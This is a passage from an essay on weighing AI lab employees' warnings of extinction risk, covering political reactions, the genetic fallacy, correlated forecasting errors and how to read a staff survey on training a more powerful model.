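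Coxon's denial that the fears were a "marketing stunt" is weak evidence, since somebody taking part in a stunt would say the same thing. His decision to give up his Anthropic shares is stronger evidence, though he still held equity in OpenAI. The political response also counts against the marketing explanation, because an advertising campaign would be badly undermined by a push to restrict the product. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

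Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, called the warnings alarmist. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports on a letter that Moreno sent to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on October 5, before the company's expected stock market listing. Moreno cited Coxon, as well as Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction and Amodei's reported estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI will go "really, really badly." He wrote that he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest in Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction.

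Moreno has a reasonable point about consistency. He wrote that investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. That price makes sense only if the company has a long and profitable future, and a one-in-four chance of disaster ought to lower it considerably. He also complained that the "panic-inducing commentary" leaves out how AI could defend Americans against the same threats. But if Amodei believes the risk is that high, keeping quiet about it until after the share sale would be much worse for investors. Moreno also treated the three men's statements as one company's message, even though Coxon had resigned to criticize that company.

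On the marketing reading, talk of extinction attracts money, but on the alarmism reading it should frighten investors away. Asking investors whether the warnings made them more or less willing to buy shares would help show which effect is larger.

Sanders treated the warnings as testimony, writing that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. The best argument for this is that these people have used models nobody else can test and seem to be speaking against their own interests, and some still work at the company they are worried about. But many may have feared AI before they were hired, in which case they are not reporting something they discovered at work. Their testimony is also mainly about the danger, so it doesn't show that they would all support the kind of ban he wants.

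These reactions did not follow party lines exactly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. But a senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

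Each reading assumes something different about why staff sound worried, and evidence could count against any of them.

| Reading | What it assumes about staff | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | They exaggerate, or their sincere fears happen to help the company | They keep giving the warnings when it costs them or the company money |
| Alarmism | Their fears go well beyond the evidence | Outside evaluators who started out skeptical see the same models and become equally worried |
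| Testimony | What they saw at work convinced them | Most of them had written the same things before they joined |

Readers can test their own judgment by imagining that staff had said the opposite. Those who dismiss lab employees' warnings of extinction as marketing should consider whether they would have believed staff who said that AI was harmless. If readers trust the warnings, they should be able to explain why they don't trust the same employees' view that their company should keep building AI.

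### Where a view comes from and how many people hold it

Dismissing a view because of how people came to hold it is a common mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. For example, suppose a critic is right that Anthropic's staff think AI is dangerous only because Anthropic hires people who already think so. The staff's agreement would then not be evidence either way, and AI could still be dangerous.

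Suppose a legislator thinks a plan has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster, and raises this to 60 percent after hearing that a lab's staff are worried. The legislator then learns that the lab hired only worried people, and should go back to 20 percent. Going down to 5 percent would treat the lab's hiring policy as evidence that the plan is safe.

The origin of a belief matters when outsiders can't inspect the evidence. If an employee publishes an argument, anyone can check it, so it doesn't matter who pays the employee. But if the employee says that an unreleased model did something alarming and can't share the records, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the employee. They should ask whether almost anything would have alarmed this person, whether the person gains from the claim, and whether a colleague who saw nothing alarming would have felt free to say so. The answers affect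 how much the testimony should count, but not whether the model really did it.

Coxon's posts contained both kinds of claim. He wrote about AI's growing abilities by appealing to progress that "we have all witnessed," which outsiders can check against released models. He also wrote that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, and there he was relying much more on what he had seen at work. His motives and earlier opinions are therefore more relevant to the second claim.

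A belief's origin can also make testimony more credible. If a lab hired people because their past forecasts about AI were accurate, their shared opinion deserves more weight than that of a random group of engineers, even though selection explains why they agree.

The other common mistake is to treat a thousand colleagues as a thousand independent witnesses. Besides relying on the same test reports, which limits the likelihood ratio of their combined endorsement, colleagues often share assumptions, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then averaging the estimates of n people is about as accurate as averaging those of this many independent people:

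n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose 1,000 employees estimate how many months it will take AI to do most of their lab's research, and each is typically wrong by 12 months. If their errors were independent, their average would typically be wrong by less than two weeks. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the average would typically be wrong by almost four months, making it about as accurate as the average of ten independent forecasters. Asking another thousand colleagues would barely help, but adding five well-informed people with no connection to the lab or to one another would improve the estimate noticeably.

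Nobody has measured this correlation at a frontier lab. It is probably lower among petition signers from several rival companies than among people on one team, although researchers move between the companies and read the same papers. It would still be wrong to count all the signers as one witness. The number of signers also matters because a company can ignore one unhappy researcher much more easily than a thousand.

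### How to read "most staff support the plan"

Imagine a headline that reads "Most staff support lab's plan to train a more powerful model." The article below it says that the lab, which has 1,000 employees, surveyed all of them. Of the 500 who answered, 400 said yes. A careful reader can get quite far with four questions:

1. **Who answered?** Only half of the staff did, so support among all staff could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. The survey has shown that most respondents support the plan, but not that most staff do.
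2. **Who could see the answers?** The lab ran the survey through staff accounts, so people may have said yes out of caution. The reader can't tell how many did, but can work out how many it would take to change the result. Support among respondents would fall below half only if more than 150 of the 400 were insincere. That would be a lot, though not impossible at a lab that had just fired some critics.
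3. **Who left?** The article mentions that 60 people have resigned since the lab announced the plan. Even if all of them had opposed it and had stayed to answer the survey, 400 of 560 respondents would have said yes, or 71 percent. Departures alone can't explain the majority.
4. **Who was hired?** Of the 500 respondents, 300 joined after the announcement, so they knew about the plan when they took the job. Among them, 270 said yes, or 90 percent. Among the 200 who were already there, 130 said yes, or 65 percent.

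The last two answers matter more together. If all 60 people who resigned had joined before the announcement and opposed the plan, support in that earlier group would have been 130 out of 260, or half. The large majority in the headline could therefore come mostly from people joining a lab whose plan they already liked and from people who disliked the plan leaving. This is the worst case, since some of the 60 probably left for better pay or to move to another city.

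Readers also need to know what the survey asked, because an employee could support training the model if outside evaluators test it first, or if competitors are going to train one anyway, and still dislike the plan as the company describes it.

A more accurate headline would be "Four in five who answered company survey back plan." The original headline would have been fair if an outside body had run an anonymous survey, 90 percent of staff had answered, and support had been just as high among people hired before the announcement. Even then, readers would want to know what those employees had seen that outsiders had not.
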